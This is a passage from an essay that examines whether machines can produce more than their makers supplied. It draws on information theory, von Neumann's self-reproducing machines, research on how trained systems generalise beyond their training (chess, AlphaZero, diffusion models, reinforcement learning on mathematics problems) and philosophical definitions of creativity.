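An intermediate meaning is also possible. The makers of AlphaZero did not know how to beat a champion, but they knew a method for finding out how, so they seem to deserve some of the credit for the result. This is probably the best way to understand Samuel's remark. But crediting the makers with the method doesn't mean the machine deserves no credit for the result, just as pupils still deserve credit for what they achieve with a good teacher's methods.

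### The exact version of the claim

If "put in" means "determined", one can state the claim mathematically. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string of symbols x and then stops. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of them. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, however long the string.

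Let f be any procedure that a computer can carry out, and let x be what it works on. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here c is a constant that does not depend on x or f. Joining the shortest program that prints x to the shortest program for f, with a few fixed lines that run the second on the output of the first, gives a program that prints f(x). The shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than this one. If x is everything that engineers give a machine to learn from and f is the learning procedure, the trained machine's complexity exceeds that of the engineers' contribution by at most c.

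The data processing inequality is a related result about information in Claude Shannon's sense, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose W is some fact about the world, X is data that bear on it, and Y is anything one produces from X without looking at W again. Then:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I(X; W) is the number of bits by which knowing the data X reduces uncertainty about the world W. Processing the data cannot yield more information about the world than the data contained. Suppose a friend draws a card and reveals only that it is red. The four suits were equally likely, so there were two bits of uncertainty about the suit, and learning the colour removes one bit. A computer cannot work out from the word "red" whether the card is a heart or a diamond, however long it runs.

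This is a serious limit on trained systems. Training cannot reveal what happened in some village on a particular day if nothing in the training data bears on it. But the inequality does not help much with theorems or chess strategies. These follow from fixed rules and could not have turned out otherwise, so they carry no information in Shannon's sense.

The digits of pi show how little the bound on complexity excludes. One old formula is

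π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, and so on without end. Three terms of the first series and two of the second already give 3.1416. A program of a few hundred bytes can continue the calculation to a billion digits. Each decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the billion digits fill about 415 megabytes even when packed as tightly as possible. That is more than a million times the length of the program.

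The digits have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few hundred bytes, because a program of that length prints them. By this measure, the program has produced almost nothing. But reading the digits aloud at one a second would take nearly 32 years, and the author, who understood the formula completely, could not have named the 700-millionth digit beforehand. The bound is correct even though the author can learn hundreds of megabytes of new facts from the output.

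### Outside input, chance and time

The bound also has conditions that people forget when they use it against machines. One is that x must include everything the machine receives, whoever supplied it. A robot that stores a megabyte of pictures every second will soon contain more information than its designers gave it, though the extra information is only a record of what it has seen.

Turing noticed a limit of the same kind in his plans for teaching machines. If a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to have other channels for receiving orders in a language.

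The bound also assumes that f involves no real chance. If a computer has a device that tosses fair coins, a two-line program can print something far more complex than itself. Finzi and colleagues show that the chance of n random bits having a complexity of n − c or less is below 1 in 2ᶜ. For a thousand tosses, the chance that the result can be compressed by even twenty bits is less than one in a million. So a machine can easily exceed the bound, but only by producing noise. The data processing inequality still holds when the processing is random, so tossing coins will not reveal the suit of the card.

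Noise therefore scores higher on this measure than a proof or a winning strategy of the same length, which makes the measure a poor guide to originality. It is also hard to apply. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that any given formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove a particular string's complexity to lie. The limit is often no more than a few thousand, while the largest AI models hold terabytes. Finding a short program for an output shows that it is simple, but nobody can prove that a particular output is very complex.

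Most importantly for the argument, the bound ignores running time. A program counts as short whether it finishes in a second or in a billion years. Using the formula for pi in the simplest way requires about 700 million terms of the first series, each worked out to a billion places, which would take an ordinary processor years. Better methods take minutes but need a longer program, and Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of the shortest program.

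In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does count time, called logical depth. As Finzi and colleagues describe it, the depth of a string is the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest possible length needs to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the best program just lists them. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to compute from that description. We would expect a table of perfect chess moves to be deep, because the rules of chess fit on a page but working out the table from them would take an enormous amount of calculation. Depth is much closer than complexity to what Turing meant by the virtue of working out consequences.

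### Information for an observer with limited time

Logical depth measures how much work went into a string, but not how much anyone could learn from it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of that, which they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. They consider an observer who has a limited time T and wants to describe some data X as briefly as possible. The observer uses a program P that assigns a probability to each possible version of the data, and the description has two parts:

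length of P + average of log₂ (1/P(X))

The second part is the number of bits still needed to pick out the data once the program is known. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the total smallest, among all programs that run within the time limit. It measures the structure the observer can find. The second part for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A repeating pattern has little of either, while coin tosses have a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

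On these measures, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits, a million-bit output still has only 256 bits of entropy in Shannon's theory, but it has close to a million for an observer with limited time. Finzi and colleagues prove this by assuming that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The output has almost no epiplexity, though, so the program has created only apparent randomness.

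Their experiments with cellular automata come closer to creating something worth learning. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

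The models soon learned all there was to learn from rule 15, which produces a regular pattern. They made no progress with rule 30. They kept improving with longer training on rule 54, which produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, so their length cannot explain the different results.

Another of their experiments bears directly on premise 4. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of how likely each symbol was to follow each of the others. The researchers showed the models part of the table, then the sequence. To predict well, a model had to use that part and estimate the rest from the symbols it had seen so far. The models learned to do both, and their accuracy matched what theory allows for a system that does both. Yet the program that generated the data never estimated anything,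 because it had the whole table. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on a similar case. A model that can predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must have worked out who did it, whereas the author may have decided at the start.

So a system can learn a skill that was not used to produce its examples and that nobody wrote into its program. This doesn't break the bound on Kolmogorov complexity, because the learning procedure counts as part of what the makers supplied, and an observer with unlimited time could derive everything from it. But the makers, like all people, have limited time, so the results of a long calculation are new information to them in a legitimate sense.

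It is less clear how much epiplexity a program can add. One version of the design-limit claim would be that a program can raise the epiplexity of its input by at most its own length plus a constant. Finzi and colleagues think this is probably false, but they have not disproved it. They have proved, again assuming that certain functions are hard to reverse, that epiplexity can grow without limit as data get longer, though only logarithmically, which is very slow. The larger values come from experiments, and the simpler method of estimating them rests partly on a heuristic. A high value also does not make the structure useful for any particular task, let alone original.

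Epiplexity can even fall when the observer has more time. When the researchers gave a model enough computing power to run rule 54 one step at a time, it seems to have learned the short rule and no longer needed to represent the travelling shapes. Much of what people call insight may likewise be a substitute for calculations too long to carry out.

### Von Neumann's threshold

According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, the mathematician John von Neumann was struck by a difference between organisms and machines. Organisms reproduce and seem to become more complex over the generations, without limit. But machines come from factories that are more complicated than they are, so a series of machines that built other machines would be expected to get simpler. This is premise 4 applied to complexity instead of knowledge. Von Neumann looked for a threshold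 above which a machine could reproduce itself and perhaps produce something more complex.

Von Neumann presented the theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. After his death, his colleague Arthur Burks completed the work and published it as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine in it has a constructor, which reads a tape and builds whatever the tape describes; a copier, which duplicates tapes; and a controller, which runs the other two in the right order.

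Suppose the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The constructor builds another of each, the copier makes a second tape, and the controller gives that tape to the new machine, which can now do the same. The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. The tape therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on for ever.

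If the description of a drill is added to the tape, the machine, which has no drill, builds a machine that has one. The new machine inherits the longer tape and passes the drill on, so the offspring has every part its parent had and one more. There is a threshold because a machine too simple to carry out whatever description it is given cannot do this. Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, reports that he and R. Nobili produced the first working version in 1994, as a cellular automaton with slightly extended rules. In their version too, self-reproduction is just one of the things a general-purpose constructor can do.

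The result is consistent with the bound because the parent, though it has no drill, carries a tape on which somebody had to describe one. The offspring's Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds that of the parent and its tape together by at most a constant.

Waiting for many generations does not help either. If the machines follow fixed rules and nothing reaches them from outside, anyone who knows the starting state and the number of steps can reconstruct the whole population. A step count of a million billion adds only about 50 bits to the description, plus a few to mark where the number ends. The machines could keep acquiring parts and abilities while the complexity of the population as a whole hardly rose. For that complexity to keep rising, the tapes would have to change in ways that the starting state did not determine, through random copying errors or contact with the outside world.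 Most such changes would ruin the machine, so something would also have to separate the few useful ones from the rest, as natural selection does among organisms.

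## How far trained systems go beyond their training

Limits on information do not determine how far a trained system can generalise, or be right about cases that differ from its examples. Researchers usually judge this by comparing the new cases with the system's training distribution, the kind and range of cases from which its makers took the examples.

### Inside and outside the distribution

Suppose engineers train a system to add by showing it 10,000 randomly chosen sums of numbers below 1,000. The sum 412 + 387 was probably not among them, but both numbers are below 1,000, so a correct answer would be generalisation within the training distribution. A correct answer to 41,200 + 38,700 would be generalisation outside it. The difference matters because a system could get the small sums roughly right by combining the answers to similar sums from its training, and that method would fail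 on the large ones.

But whether a case is outside the distribution depends on how one describes the distribution. The 10,000 examples can be accurately described as sums of numbers below 1,000, which puts the large sum outside, or as sums of whole numbers, which puts it inside even though the engineers happened to pick only small ones.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025), a collection of mathematics problems for testing language models, avoids this problem by fixing the description in advance. It generates problems from templates and assigns each a level of complexity. One template asks how many rectangles can be formed from the sides and diagonals of a regular polygon. A model trains on problems up to a chosen level, and anything above that level counts as outside its training. A question about an octagon can therefore count as inside the training and the same question about a dodecagon as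 outside, though a geometer might well call them the same problem.

Even this only establishes what is outside the last round of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which may have included many dodecagons. People can also define training broadly, as everything ever written, to argue that machines never leave it, or narrowly, as a list of exact examples, to argue that they leave it all the time. Asking how a particular system got from its examples to its new results is more informative.

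### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a system that only imitates people can be better than the best of them. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess server. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each model learned only from players rated up to a certain limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500, with higher ratings for stronger players. Each then played 300 games against three settings of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

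The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score more than nine points out of ten, so the first model would easily have beaten any player it learned from.

The models did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it predicts for a player. Near 0, it almost always picks the move it rates most probable. Suppose three players face a position in which A is the best move, and each finds it 40% of the time. When they miss it, one always plays B, another C and the other D. A model that imitates all three will give A a probability of 40% and the three mistakes 20% each. If it picks moves in those proportions, it plays A only as often as the players do, but if it always picks the most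 probable move, it plays A every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation alone cannot achieve this, at least when each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A perfect imitator of k players gives every move the average of their probabilities:

model(move) = [player₁(move) + player₂(move) + … + playerₖ(move)] / k

Its average result then equals the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote.

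A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If all three players in the example had played B whenever they missed A, the model would have rated B at 60% and played it every time, which is worse than any of them. This may be why the model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 is not like one rated 2000 who makes random slips. In positions that came up often, the players' choices became less varied as the ceiling rose, which fits this explanation. However, the comparison involves only three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur.

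The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder. The researchers say their results show the removal of errors, not new abstract reasoning. Besides the small chess models, they tested language models of up to seven billion weights on reading, and a lower temperature improved those answers too.

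So a system can exceed each of its teachers using only what they collectively supplied. A defender of the design-limit claim can accept this result without much trouble if they count all the players as makers.

### Search and self-play

Averaging human games cannot explain AlphaZero's strength, because it trained on none. Its network takes in a chess position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program searches through possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the promising ones, and the move it chooses is usually better than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's first choice moves closer to the result of the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game. A better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. Because the rules decide who has won, the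 program's strength is not limited by a teacher's. Its own games supply the training examples, so the training distribution also changes as it improves.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network and found that much of what it had learned corresponded to ideas human players use, although it had started with none of them. This is a large difference from Samuel's program, which could only choose from the features he had listed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the network had also learned ideas that people lack, and whether people could learn them from it.

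They needed a way to find an idea without knowing what it was. When the network processes a position, it produces thousands of internal numbers, which one can write as a list z. The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights v, which turns z into a single score by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. They took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior sequences from the same search. They then looked for a v that satisfied

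v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(inferior)

at each step, while keeping the weights in v as small as possible in total, which tends to make most of them zero. Such a v picks out something that the preferred plan has more of. They also looked for concepts that a preferred plan has less of, since a good plan may work by avoiding something.

To find the useful concepts, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about positions showing a given concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped another 27.1% whose concept vectors could not be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

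Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without any description of what the concepts were. Out of 12 puzzles, one went from 0 correct to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15 or 16 (the published table gives 15, but its percentage matches 16). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

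In one puzzle, a grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This apparent waste of time weakened the position of Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but they did not expect the two to be combined in this way.

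The evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts is fairly weak. There were only four, and all received the same kind of teaching, so there was no comparison group. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for more unusual moves. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. There is much stronger evidence that AlphaZero had found good plans that world champions missed, since the four solved only 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching.

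A chess model newer than AlphaZero (2017) shows a related pattern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may represent something unfamiliar that is not a new idea anyone could use.

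### Pictures made from patches

Image generators raise a different puzzle, because their training objective seems to rule out new pictures. A diffusion model learns to estimate how to remove random noise that its makers have added to pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a model that learned to do this perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures.

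Call the noisy picture x. Apart from a scale factor, the ideal correction is

Σ W(p | x) × (s·p − x)

where the sum covers every training picture p, and s shrinks each picture to suit the amount of noise. W(p | x) is the probability that x is a noisy copy of p. Each training picture therefore pulls x towards itself, and the likeliest source pulls hardest. As x gets closer to that picture, the probability rises and the pull gets stronger still, until x has turned into the picture. Any originality must come from the model's failure to reach the objective its designers set.

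Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The first is locality, meaning the correction to a pixel depends only on the pixels around it, so distant parts of x can move towards different training pictures. The second is equivariance, meaning the network treats a patch of the picture the same way wherever it appears, so a patch from the corner of one picture can end up in the middle of another. The result is a mosaic in which each small area resembles a patch of some training picture, though the whole may resemble none of them.

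In the simplest case, there are two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and the local method corrects each pixel by looking at the three-by-three square of pixels around it. The ideal method can produce only the two training pictures, but the local method can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its square. Stripes two pixels wide are allowed, because a black pixel at the edge of a stripe has six black pixels in its square, counting itself, and three white ones. A single black dot on a white background is not allowed. The number of pictures the local method can produce grows exponentially with the size of the image.

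The theory gives a formula that generates pictures without training, but it requires measuring how the patches shrink during the process. Kamb and Ganguli fed the same noise to the formula and to trained networks, then compared the pictures pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. Their abstract gives a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces). The detailed results in the paper range from 0.89 to 0.96. Where the trained networks produced trousers with three legs, the formula did too. Near the end of the process, each area of the picture depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so it can become a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

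Many diffusion models also have attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. For one public model with attention, the median agreement fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a formula that only memorised the training pictures. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object. Kamb and Ganguli do not have a full theory of how it does this, so their results explain small networks much better than the large generators people use.

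This case does not fit the design-limit claim neatly. The designers chose an objective that favoured copying, and the new pictures appeared because the network could not meet it. A defender of the claim can reply that the designers also chose a convolutional network and that every patch came from the training pictures. Both points are true, but engineers had adopted convolution for other purposes long before diffusion models existed. Whether the pictures lie outside the training distribution again depends on how they are described, since each patch taken alone lies inside it.

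### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

The chess and image results show systems going further beyond their training than one might expect. Sun and colleagues designed their mathematics problems to find the limit. The problems test three kinds of generalisation adapted from the philosopher Margaret Boden's types of creativity.

Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to a harder case, such as a dodecagon instead of an octagon. Compositional generalisation means combining methods learned separately. For example, a model might be trained to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, to find the roots of polynomials. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

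Transformative generalisation requires replacing the practised method with a different one. In training, for example, a model goes through the cases to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The test asks how many words of length n can be made from three letters when each is available n − 1 times. Going through the cases becomes impractical as n grows. But without that limit on each letter there would be 3ⁿ words, and the only ones that break it are the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

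Sun and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each with seven billion weights, on 1,000 problems for each test. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Both models showed the same patterns. The scores here are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The model did best on harder versions of the problems it had practised. On logic puzzles, where it had started at 30%, its score rose by 61 percentage points at the levels it had practised and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised levels and 8 on harder ones. There was also a limit to how far the gains extended. On greatest common divisor problems, training at levels 1 and 2 raised the level 3 score from 6% to 10%, but the level 5 score stayed at 3% even after training at levels 1 to 4.

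Training helped less with problems that required combining two skills. It raised the score on one kind of polygon problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but scores for most skill combinations rose by 6 points or less. The combination of greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

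On problems that needed a new method, scores after training were often 0%. Scores on one type rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier problems. Before training, the model scored 70% on matrix-rank problems that needed a new method. Training lowered that score by 30 points while raising the score on ordinary matrix-rank problems by 56 points.

These failures are not very surprising, since the training rewarded only the familiar method. They show that practising one method does not produce another, at least in a small model trained on 1,000 problems. A larger system with different training might do better, so the failures do not rule out a machine finding a new method.

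Sun and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) only on problems of increasing complexity. All four started with nearly full marks, but their scores fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. In one task about distributing letters among containers, dozens of attempts produced no correct answer at the sixth level of complexity, although a systematic method would need to track only 36 intermediate states. When DeepSeek-R1 got matrix problems wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its reasoning at the first level but less than 40% at the seventh, where it guessed more. Most of the calculations it did were correct.

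*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives scores on the same test for two newer models, 53.4 for Olmo 3.1 Think and 47.7 for Qwen 3, both with 32 billion weights. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the newer models are any better at finding new methods.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

These results are part of a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In mathematics and programming, the model usually receives a reward of 1 if an automatic checker accepts its answer and 0 if it does not.

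To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k. They let a model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

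Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance on each of ten problems. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt at each problem, its average rises from 1 correct answer to 5.4. With a hundred attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained one solves six.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning, and ran similar tests on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage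 points at 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. To check, the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest questions the models could solve in a set of school problems. The base model solved 25 of these and reasoned correctly at least once on 24. The trained model also solved 25 and reasoned correctly on 23, so luck does not explain the result.

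*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues instead that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if the training runs long enough. Sun and colleagues report that *ProRL* found the most benefit on tasks where the base model did badly at first, but they saw no such regular pattern in their own results.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests the sharpening view more directly, using families of programming problems that the base model never solved in a large number of attempts. A model can't learn from a reward of 1 or 0 if every attempt gets 0, so the researchers began by rewarding partial success. They also tried ordering the problems by difficulty and reusing earlier successes. The score stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly to almost perfect. A finite number of attempts can't prove that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero, but an ability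 that goes from never appearing to nearly always working is new in any practical sense.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, its method first adds a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the result. The gains are therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's answers. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a very small test on the newer Qwen3-14B, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Losing one problem out of thirty would cause a fall of that size, so the result is weak evidence.

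The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes language models more reliable at what they can already do, but that it can add new abilities when a model gets some reward before it can solve the whole problem. This may also be why AlphaZero kept discovering new strategies. It played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and it never went long without winning.

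The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability the base model already has. Yue and colleagues point out that random symbols would eventually spell out a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, so they kept k, the number of attempts, within a practical range. But there is no natural cutoff. Ashby would have said that a solution appearing once in a thousand attempts still has to be selected, and that training does this selecting when it makes the solution appear most of the time.

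### Games without instructions

A test in which a system has to discover even the goal comes closer to what people usually mean by going beyond training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan accordingly. The games avoid language and specialised knowledge, relying only on basic notions that the designers assume everyone has. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before ARC-AGI-3 launched, explains that earlier versions of the test required only reasoning about fixed puzzles.

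The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that finishes a game by trying everything scores badly. People could solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Those systems may have finished more than 1% of the games, since taking extra actions lowers the score. The result also doesn't show what later systems can do.

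A high score would not show how a model came to play well. Once the format is public, developers can train their systems on similar games, which would make the test less new to those systems than it was to the March models. But even a similar game has its own rules and goal, and a player without instructions has to discover them by playing.

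## What creativity requires of a product and of its maker

A player who works out an unfamiliar game and wins has gone beyond any examples, but hasn't necessarily been creative. Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is new and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this is so widely accepted among them that it is known as the standard definition. A random string of letters is probably new but worthless, and a photocopy of a good poem is valuable but not new, so neither is creative. Many philosophers think the definition is incomplete because it doesn't mention how the product came about.

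The standard definition counts all four of the following products as creative, because each is new and valuable in some way. A snowflake has an intricate shape that no other snowflake has had. Some animals have wings, although their distant ancestors had none. A chess program wins with an opening move that nobody has tried before. In an example invented by the philosopher Berys Gaut, someone walking through a studio knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful picture. Anyone who wants to exclude one of these products has to add a condition to the definition.

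### New to whom, and valuable in what way

Boden requires a creative product to be surprising as well as new and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz invented calculus too. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, gives the example of a child who comes up with an old joke on her own, that a baseball player might go to jail for stealing second base.

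An idea that is new in history must also be new to whoever has it, so newness to the maker is the more basic requirement. This requirement is awkward to apply to a cloud, which has no ideas. For a chess program, we can reasonably check instead whether the move was in its stored openings or training games. A machine could therefore meet the requirement by rediscovering a known theorem that was not in its stored or training data.

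The value condition is more controversial. An ingenious new method of torture seems creative, but it is hard to call it good. Gaut replies that it need only be good of its kind, as a method of torture. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird answer with the example of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly. It is no good even for torture, but they think it may still be creative. They also mention the inventor Nikola Tesla's plan, described in a 1933 interview, to photograph people's thoughts. Tesla wrongly believed that a thought forms an image on the retina, and nothing came of the idea.

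Brainard thinks Tesla still gained something, because he came to understand how one could read minds if his beliefs about the eye were true. In her view, creativity always has this kind of value, since the creator learns something. This keeps the value condition but makes it much weaker, because almost any deliberate thinking teaches the thinker something. It also shifts the requirement from the product to its maker, and neither a cloud nor a lineage of birds learns anything in her sense.

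### Changing the rules

Boden divides creativity into three types. Combinational creativity joins old ideas, as when someone adds wings to a horse and gets Pegasus. She explains the other two using the idea of a conceptual space, which is a set of basic elements and the rules for combining them. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules already allowed. English grammar lets a writer put any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens put seven before "sinner" when he described Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow something that was impossible before. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in the same key. Kekulé, who discovered the ring structure of benzene, gave up the assumption that a molecule must be an open chain.

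People who say that machines only recombine usually mean that a machine cannot transform anything. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins put Boden's scheme into a formal version that casts doubt on this. It has four main parts:

- U, the universe, which contains every possible item of the relevant kind, good or bad, allowed or not
- R, the rules that pick out which of these items belong to the conceptual space
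- T, the rules for searching, which lead from items already found to new ones
- E, the rules for scoring what the search finds

For music, U might contain every sequence of notes, while R includes the rule about the home key. T describes a composer's working habits and E a listener's taste. Two composers who accept the same R can find very different pieces because they search differently. A search can also produce a piece that breaks R, and if E rates that piece highly, that is a reason to change R.

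Changing R sounds quite different from searching, but Wiggins pointed out that one can describe it as a search through sets of rules. Euclid's geometry, for example, rests on five postulates. If a program may keep, drop or deny each of them, it has 3⁵ = 243 sets of postulates to consider. The fifth postulate amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it. The Russian mathematician Lobachevsky built his geometry on more or less the set that keeps the first four postulates and denies the fifth. A program that found this set would change the rules of geometry by searching 243 sets of postulates.

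This undercuts the claim that machines only recombine. If searching among sets of rules counts as transformation, a simple program can transform geometry. If it doesn't, it is hard to say how Lobachevsky did more than explore. A defender can reply that the program's makers fixed the larger space when they allowed only three choices. But a program that writes other programs can search among all the rules a computer could follow, and nobody has shown that people can use rules outside that space.

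The argument still proves less than it seems to, because a program can list all 243 sets in a moment, but the list does not show which set is worth years of work. Lobachevsky saw that his was. The old standards may not help, since a listener who judges music by how firmly it returns to the home key, for example, will rate Schoenberg poorly. Whoever changes the rules therefore needs a way to judge the change, and a machine might lack that even if it can change rules easily.

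### Agency

Gaut would exclude the snowflake because no agent made it, and the spilled paint because the person who spilled it did not mean to make a picture. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, give three arguments for requiring agency. The first concerns how people justify calling something creative. An admirer of Jackson Pollock's *White Light* would probably describe how he dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he was trying to do. The second is that it sounds confused to say that *Guernica* is creative but that no one is responsible for it. For the third, they imagine a world whose inhabitants produce the equivalents of our art and technology by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and they think it would contain no creativity. They also point out that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we don't praise people for things they are not responsible for.

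Paul and Stokes do not claim that any of these arguments is conclusive by itself. The *Guernica* example is weaker than it looks, since the sentence might sound odd only because everyone knows that paintings have painters. The argument from the imagined world depends on an intuition that someone who admires birds' nests may not share.

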